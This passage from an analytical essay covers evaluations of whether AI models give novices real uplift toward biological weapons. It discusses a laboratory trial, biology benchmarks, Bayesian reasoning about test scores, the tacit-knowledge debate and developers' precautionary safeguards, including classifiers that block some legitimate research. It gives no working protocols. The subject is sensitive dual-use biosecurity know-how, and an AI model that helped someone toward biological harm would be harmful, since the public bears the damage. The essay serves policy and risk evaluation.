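The reanalysis weakens the argument that only a lack of hands-on skill held the novices back. SecureBio has taken a side in that dispute, since Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argued nine days earlier, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, that laboratory inexperience is a weak safeguard. But the counts in the reanalysis come from the participants' own notebooks and don't depend on anyone's view of tacit knowledge.

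### Better advice and better results

Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and they think future trials could find greater uplift. That is plausible because a better model should directly help novices choose pieces of DNA, but the models' improvement is not yet evidence that novices would succeed more often.

A test of advice covers only the model's reply, but the Oxford trial on medical advice showed that people may not use a correct reply. In the laboratory trial, a better reply would also have changed the rest of the conversation, and the transcripts from 2025 can't show what the participant would have asked next.

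Better advice on cloning could have raised the share of people with models who completed all three core tasks to about 18% at most. Only 14 of the 77 completed the virus production task, which didn't depend on success at cloning because the researchers supplied the DNA. A rate of 18% would still have been a statistically significant improvement over the internet group's 6.6%. The limit could be somewhat higher, because people who finished cloning early would have had more time for the virus. But 17 of the 29 people with a workable cloning plan still failed, so a good plan was often not enough.

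Recent models don't always produce a good plan either. GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score, 30.6%, on *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a benchmark of planning tasks in molecular cloning. It passed 27% of the tasks that required a full laboratory protocol. Given ten attempts at each of the 50 tasks, it failed 14 of them every time. It would have failed only about two if every task had been equally hard, with a 27% chance of success on each attempt, so some tasks were evidently beyond it and trying again was little help.

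These results don't contradict the reanalysis, because the trial's cloning task was simpler than real cloning, and a model could handle it while failing harder tasks. When models failed on the benchmark, they usually had the basic knowledge but made an error that an experienced molecular biologist would routinely have caught. An expert can fix such an error or pick the best of ten plans, but a novice may spend a week finding out that the plan was wrong.

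More than a year after the trial ended, nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models. Until someone does, the evidence that these models help novices in the lab more than earlier ones did consists of better answers to written questions.

### Keeping up with the models

Luca Righetti, a METR researcher and one of the trial's senior authors, would like to see such trials about every six months. In a METR post, he explains that AI companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and deciding how to release it, while a careful trial takes much longer. Four leading models came out during the eight weeks of this trial. So instead of running a trial for every release, companies would keep testing each model with benchmarks, and the periodic trials would show how far those benchmarks can be trusted.

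This plan accepts some risk between trials. If a trial shows that a model's safeguards are too weak, the company can strengthen them when it runs the model on its own computers, but not when it has already published the weights, because anyone may have a copy. Righetti says his proposal applies only where a company can reverse its decision to a meaningful degree and where a few months of higher risk would be tolerable.

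The trial cost $1.9 million, or roughly $12,000 per participant. By his estimates, that is more than the Virology Capabilities Test ($0.4 million) but less than LAB-Bench ($2.9 million). He considers finding the right staff a bigger obstacle than money, since four people had to work on little else for over a year. They designed and piloted the tasks, got ethical approval and recruited the participants. Someone also had to check hundreds of pages for bad advice.

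He notes that adding another model is easy once the participants are in place. Comparing models is harder. If the researchers had split the 77 people between two models, each half would have produced about two successes, too few to tell the models apart.

Righetti doesn't think a trial should be the only evidence. A trial measures a model's abilities together with people's skill in using it, and both may improve afterward as users gain experience and other companies build tools around the model. A trial can therefore underestimate how much the model helps people a year later. This trial could also overestimate the real effects, because it supplied a well-equipped laboratory and left out the work of acquiring materials, so participants avoided obstacles that might have stopped them elsewhere. Righetti says we don't yet know whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real effects,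 and that future studies should look into this.

He also advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they need them. The filters that block dangerous biological requests probably took months to develop, and using them early gives a company time to fix those that refuse legitimate scientific questions.

### Are novices the right people to test?

A common objection to the trial is that it tested the wrong people. A beginner is unlikely to make a dangerous virus with or without a chatbot, whereas a trained biologist may need help with only one or two steps. If a model raised a novice's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2% and a trained person's from 10% to 15%, the trained person would gain 5 percentage points, 50 times as much as the novice, even though the novice's relative gain would be larger. A study of novices alone would miss this larger increase in risk per person.

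However, there are far more novices than trained biologists. If 50 times as many novices as biologists tried, the model would add the same number of expected successes in both groups. Which group matters more therefore depends on how many people in each would try, and a laboratory trial can't measure that.

It's unclear whether trained people would benefit more from a model than novices would. Trained people can ask precise questions and recognise a wrong answer, and Hong and colleagues suggest this may explain why AI has sped up trained researchers' work in other studies. But they have less to learn from a model. In METR's first trial with software developers, AI slowed people down most on the tasks they knew best.

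The main argument for testing novices is that AI companies are particularly worried about them. Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google increased their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background to develop biological weapons. The trial tested part of that concern directly. It also measured how often novices succeed without AI, which experts had disagreed about. Righetti argues that this baseline will make it easier to interpret a later trial that finds a gain of, say, 15 percentage points.

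He agrees with the critics that novices are only one part of the problem, and he wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now. Experts are harder to recruit and their skills vary more, but with around a hundred of them, random assignment might even out the differences, especially if they all had similar training, such as a few years of postdoctoral research. Active Site suggests PhD students as one group to test next.

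Trained participants would also succeed more often, so the trial could be smaller. If 40% of them completed the tasks without AI and 60% with it, about 100 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference, compared with the 350 needed to detect a doubling among novices. Such a trial could use the same harmless materials and well-understood tasks. It would not show whether models help a team of experts design something new. Righetti expects that to be much harder to test, because there is no established procedure to measure success against and the research itself could be dangerous.

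## How confident can conclusions about biorisk be?

Nobody has shown whether an AI model would help someone carry out a biological attack. Leading models do well on written biology tests, but the laboratory trial of novices was too small to rule out that models more than double a novice's chances of success. AI companies still have to decide how to release each model, so they need to know how much a test result should change their minds.

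### Why a low score is more informative than a high one

If a model can't answer fairly easy questions about laboratory work, it probably can't guide a novice through that work. Ho and Berg therefore treat a low score on a written biology test as good evidence that the model adds very little risk. They consider a high score very ambiguous, because a model may answer correctly and still be of little use to someone in a laboratory.

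Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how large this asymmetry can be. If *U* means that the model gives novices real uplift, then

*P*(*U* | high score) = *P*(high score | *U*) × *P*(*U*) / *P*(high score)

The following numbers are invented. Before testing a model, we think there is a 20% chance that it gives real uplift. Its chance of a high score is 95% if it does and 80% if it doesn't. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would give real uplift, and 190 of those would score high. Of the other 800, 640 would also score high. So 190 of the 830 high scorers, or about 23%, would give real uplift, compared with 10 of the 170 low scorers, or about 6%.

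A high score therefore raises the estimate by three percentage points, and a low score cuts it by 14. But only 17% of the models get a low score, and that share shrinks as models improve. Once every new model scores high, the test can no longer lower the estimate. This has already happened with the older biology benchmarks that models have saturated.

The 80% is the chance that a model does well on the test without being much help in real life, so it should be higher if the benchmark gap is larger. The table changes only this number.

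| Chance that a model without real uplift scores high | Estimate after a high score | Estimate after a low score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 1% |
| 30% | 44% | 2% |
| 80% | 23% | 6% |
| 95% | 20% | 20% |

Two people who both start at 20% and agree on the score can still end up at 44% and 23% because they disagree about the gap. Experts disagree about the gap in software, where they have far more data, so we shouldn't expect them to agree about it in biology.

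Adding more written tests raises the estimate less than adding independent ones would. High scores on two independent tests would raise it to 26%, but written tests all leave out the manual work, so a model that passes one without being useful will probably pass the next.

A low score is reassuring only if the evaluator has elicited the model's full abilities. Suppose that refusals and poor prompting cut the chance of a high score to 60% for models that provide real uplift and 50% for the rest. A low score would then lower the estimated probability of real uplift only from 20% to 17%. A low score on a very hard test is also weak reassurance, because a model could fail the test and still be able to help a beginner.

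### From a written answer to real harm

Someone with a correct plan would still need the skill, equipment, materials and time to carry it out, and would have to avoid detection. Evaluations have covered some of these requirements much more than others.

| Requirement | What evaluations have covered |
|---|---|
| Knowledge and a plan | Many written tests, and novices working on a computer |
| Practical skill | One large trial, with harmless materials and separate tasks |
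| Equipment | Almost nothing, since the trial supplied a laboratory |
| Materials | Exercises on paper or on a computer |
| Time | Eight weeks of laboratory work, and experts' estimates of time saved |
| Avoiding detection | Planning on paper |

Some of these gaps will probably remain. Steph Guerra, who heads RAND's work on AI and biology, pointed out in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* that nobody can test biorisk from end to end, because that would mean testing someone actually building a weapon. Even a safer study of part of the process may be impossible or unwise. By contrast, evaluators can test hacking by letting a model attack a copy of a real computer system and seeing whether it gets in.

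A large gain on a test of one step can correspond to a small gain in the chance of completing the whole process. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a person has a 20% chance of finding a workable plan, a 10% chance of carrying it out in the laboratory and a 5% chance of getting past everything else. The overall chance of success is 0.1%. If a model raises the chance of finding a plan to 80%, the overall chance rises to 0.4%. A written test would show a gain of 60 percentage points, although the overall chance of success rose by only 0.3 points.

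Sceptics can use this example to argue that nearly every attempt would fail with or without the model, while people who worry about the risk can argue that it has quadrupled, however difficult the other steps are. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent. A model might also encourage more people to try, or give a plan that looks workable but causes trouble several steps later.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

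Much of the disagreement is about practical skill, particularly how much of it is tacit knowledge. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who is at George Mason University and studies biological weapons programmes, argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that tacit knowledge is a lasting barrier. Her main examples come from the Soviet Union.

A Russian institute designed an anthrax weapon and sent samples and extensive protocols to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The factory staff couldn't produce the weapon from the documents. They needed a team from the institute to come and work beside them, and then had to adapt the process to local equipment and conditions. It took five years to achieve production, even though the people involved were professionals with state support.

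Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks a model's instructions have the same limits as other written documents, because some know-how is unconscious and experts can't write it down. Some belongs to a team and largely disappears when the team breaks up. A novice also can't tell whether a model's advice is right, and a group that has to hide will find it harder to organise itself in a way that helps people learn. She adds that most assessments stop at the design of a biological agent, although an agent is not yet a weapon and each later stage needs different skills.

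Stepnogorsk is strong evidence that written instructions can be insufficient, but it's weaker evidence about AI, because a model, unlike a document, can answer follow-up questions. The Soviet goal was also to mass-produce a weapon, which may require more shared know-how than a small group with a more modest aim would need. Her point about novices has better support from recent evidence, since many participants in the laboratory trial followed cloning plans that could not have worked.

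SecureBio's scientists argued the opposite in October 2026. Jia and colleagues think people use the term "tacit knowledge" for skills that vary enormously in difficulty. By their estimates, a beginner can learn manual techniques such as measuring liquids in days with supervision or weeks without it. Following a whole procedure and recognising common failures takes weeks to months. Adjusting a procedure to new conditions takes months to years, and diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years.

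They accept that this last kind of judgement is a real barrier for novices, but claim that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, which are widespread. US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and about 7,500 students a year take part in iGEM, a competition to engineer biological systems. Many procedures also tolerate a fair number of mistakes.

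Most of those students had teachers, a working laboratory and procedures already tested there. The novices in the trial had the laboratory but no teacher. About four in five learned to measure small volumes, but fewer than one in five produced the virus. This result fits Jia and colleagues' estimates, because eight weeks is enough to learn manual techniques but may be too short for the rest. It also fits the view that the written material available to the novices lacked something important. An eight-week trial can't show whether a barrier would delay someone for four months or stop them permanently.

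The two sides disagree less about how people acquire skills than about which skills a dangerous project requires. Researchers can't easily settle the second question in public, because a precise account of the easiest route would itself be dangerous.

Work from RAND mostly supports the view that the barrier is weakening, though it doesn't show by how much. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments create a false sense of security when they rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed the complex chemistry needed to build a bomb. They also asked three 2024 models how to recover a live virus from synthetic DNA, and report that the guidance was accurate. They conclude that such models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons.

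That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The bomb-maker worked with chemicals, not living cells, and we know about him because he succeeded, while people who tried something similar and gave up leave fewer traces. The dialogues test whether a model can give correct answers, but not whether a novice would ask those questions or succeed by following the answers. In the laboratory trial, newer models gave novices a lot of wrong advice on a simplified task.

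In another RAND study, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven AI agents on specialised programs for biological research. The agents managed the first steps of selecting and operating the programs, which could reduce the expertise a user needs. The researchers recommend testing separately whether agents can also design something with the programs.

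A person might also avoid the manual work. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) compares the laboratory trial with the study of novices on a computer and concludes that knowledge barriers are falling faster than physical ones. It points to a case that neither study covered, in which a novice designs an experiment with AI and has trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. The novice's lack of skill would then matter much less, so the better results from the computer study would be the relevant ones.

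Automated laboratories still need experts. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where agents turn written requests into experiments. People built it, prepared the chemicals, replaced supplies and helped when equipment failed. The demonstrations involved only DNA and RNA, not cells or animals, and did not test whether novices could do dangerous work. But the person requesting an experiment doesn't need expertise as long as somebody at the laboratory has it, so it is important for such laboratories to check customers' requests before running them.

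### Why a trial can err in either direction

Laboratory trials provide better evidence than written tests, but as Righetti noted, they can overstate real effects by supplying a laboratory and materials. Participants in the 2025 trial also had models without safety filters, so they got help that ordinary users might not get.

Trials can also understate the risk, because models and people's skill in using them keep improving afterwards. Ho and Berg add that real attackers could have much more time, motivation and persistence than the participants.

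Because the trial supplies the laboratory, it also can't detect any help a model would have given people in finding equipment or managing without it. Supplying the laboratory can therefore both exaggerate the danger and hide part of the uplift. Nobody has measured any of these errors, so we can't add them up to get a corrected figure.

The trial was also small. With success rates as low as those in 2025, a trial with about 75 people in each group has only around a 30% chance of detecting a doubling. If we start from the invented 20% and assume a 5% chance of a false positive, a trial that finds no significant difference should lower the estimate to about 16%. People were therefore wrong to treat the result as proof that models are harmless, and also wrong to ignore it.

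### How developers decided without certainty

Companies have to choose protections for their models before this uncertainty is resolved. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, although it had not determined that the model had reached the threshold for dangerous capabilities that requires them. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy also requires stronger protections if Anthropic hasn't yet established that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold.

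The protections included more than 100 security controls against theft of the model, as well as classifiers, programs that monitor conversations and block a narrow class of harmful information. Anthropic admitted that the classifiers might sometimes block legitimate questions. It said it might remove or adjust the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had begun preparing the protections before it had a model that needed them, because it expected upcoming models to come closer to the threshold. Early preparation made it easier to be cautious when the evidence was unclear.

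OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. It rated the system "High" for biological and chemical risk, a category for models that could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI acknowledged in the *ChatGPT agent system card* that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could give a novice such help. Fortune (2025) quoted OpenAI's Boaz Barak, who later proposed the messiness tax, as saying that a release without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". The safeguards included training the system to refuse dangerous requests and flagging suspicious ones for expert review.

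OpenAI repeated the precautionary rating for *GPT-5* in almost the same words. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, praised the decision on ChatGPT agent and recommended the approach to other developers.

By 2026, Anthropic was asking two separate questions about each model. The first, which it calls CB-1, is whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons. The second, CB-2, is whether it could replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new ones. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company answered yes to the first and no to the second. (The two are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 is the public version with extra safeguards.)

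Anthropic handled uncertainty differently for CB-1 and CB-2. It assigned CB-1 by default because it lacked compelling evidence to the contrary. Mythos 5 scored 56% on the Virology Capabilities Test, far above the experts' average, but Anthropic treated its automated tests as only one indicator among several. For CB-2, it had to judge whether the model had crossed the threshold, and it found this much harder than with earlier models.

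The strongest evidence for CB-2 came from an exercise on protecting crops. Six biologists, three of them plant disease specialists, were each paired with an expert in using language models and had 16 hours to design a defence against a hypothetical engineered plant disease. Two of the three non-specialist teams did better than all the specialist teams. The graders estimated that such work would otherwise have taken 40 to 95 working days.

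Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That may be right, but with six teams, chance alone would put two non-specialist teams in the first two places one time in five. Every team had the model, so we don't know how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it. The time saved is also only the graders' estimate.

Anthropic cited the model's weakness at coming up with new ideas and its poor strategic judgement as evidence that it had not reached CB-2. The model often went ahead with plans after noticing flaws in them, and reviewers repeatedly had to make it revise overly optimistic designs. Anthropic also couldn't test in a laboratory whether the designs would work. It gave less weight to impressive test results because AI tends to do worse in real settings than on well-specified tasks. The company was most familiar with this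 effect in software engineering but believed it also applied to biological research.

The benchmark gap was one of Anthropic's reasons for giving the less alarming answer about whether the model had crossed the threshold. That is reasonable if the gap in biology resembles the one in software, but nobody has measured it in biology. If the gap were smaller, the same results would be stronger evidence that the model had crossed it.

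Anthropic thought Fable 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers even below the CB-2 threshold, so it added new classifiers that pass many biology questions to an older, weaker model. It planned to give vetted researchers access to the full version. The company judged the remaining risk from new weapons to be low, but higher than for any earlier model and very uncertain.

Anthropic's later decisions followed the same pattern. In July, it treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. In September, it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty" and kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5.

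Outsiders have little to check these judgements against. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, agrees that the model probably doesn't reach CB-2. But the post criticises the decision for depending heavily on the opinions of possibly fewer than ten experts, and Anthropic for disclosing no independent assessment of the chemical and biological risks. It also says that one automated test probably understated the model's ability, because by its estimate the human participants received two to ten times as many resources.

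### Is plausibility enough?

The argument for precaution is that a biological attack could do such enormous damage that a company should act on a plausible risk without waiting for proof. One can write this as a comparison of costs. Safeguards are worthwhile if

*p* × *d* × *r* × *H* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that the model gives real uplift, *d* is the extra yearly chance of an attack if it does, *r* is the share of that extra risk that the safeguards remove, *H* is the harm from an attack and *C* is the yearly cost of the safeguards, including any useful research they prevent.

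Suppose *d* is one in 10,000, *r* is one half and *H* is $1 trillion, all invented for the example. The safeguards are then worth $50 million a year multiplied by *p*. After the high score in the earlier example, *p* is 23% and they are worth about $11.5 million a year. After the low score, *p* is 6% and they are worth about $3 million. After either score, a company should adopt safeguards that cost $1 million and reject safeguards that cost $50 million. It should adopt safeguards that cost $5 million only after the high score.

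Plausibility is therefore enough to justify safeguards that impose little burden, and further evidence about the model may not change that decision. It isn't enough to justify safeguards regardless of their burden. The values of *d* and *r* are also at least as uncertain as *p*, and biology benchmarks provide no information about how many people would attempt an attack. The Irish Times quotes David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, as saying that scientists have not yet reached a consensus on the level of risk.

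The safeguards probably hinder legitimate users more than they used to. Anthropic designed its 2025 classifiers to block a narrow class of information, whereas those it added to Fable 5 cover far more of biology. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of questions that trigger them "sometimes comically" broad. Anthropic acknowledged that it had put coverage first to launch sooner, and planned to make the classifiers more precise later. Access for vetted researchers should reduce the burden, though it may not help a student or a small laboratory that hasn't applied.

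Different mistakes also harm different people. Most of the harm from an attack would fall on the public, so a company that considered only its own losses would spend too little on prevention. When a filter blocks useful research, much of the harm falls on scientists and patients, so a company that feared being blamed for an attack could block too much.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects to starting from worst cases. She argues that exaggerated assessments have limited useful technology and led to expensive, ineffective biosecurity programmes after the attacks of September 11, 2001. She would rather study how scientists actually use AI, strengthen export controls and add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. There is a strong argument for export controls and inspections, since they would help whether or not AI gives novices real uplift. But they don't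 replace a company's own safeguards, and a company can loosen a filter more easily than a government can repeal a law.

A harder objection is that no evidence could refute the case for precaution. If a model does badly on a test, the next one may do better. If it does well, the company can't rule out the risk. If a trial finds no effect, it was too small or the models were too old. Each of these replies can be correct, as the last one is for the 2025 trial, but together they could justify keeping every safeguard forever. Anthropic's CB-1 decision is open to this criticism because the company didn't say what evidence would change its mind.

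This problem comes from weak tests and from not deciding in advance what would count as reassuring, and companies could address both. A trial with 350 people in each group would have about a 90% chance of detecting a doubling, and would cost about $8.4 million at the earlier trial's price per participant. If it found no significant difference, the estimate in the example would fall from 20% to less than 3%.

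The result would apply only to the models, the kind of participants and the steps included in the trial. A company could still commit beforehand to relaxing certain filters, for models no more capable than those tested, if the trial found no effect. It could also decide which result would lead it to tighten the filters.
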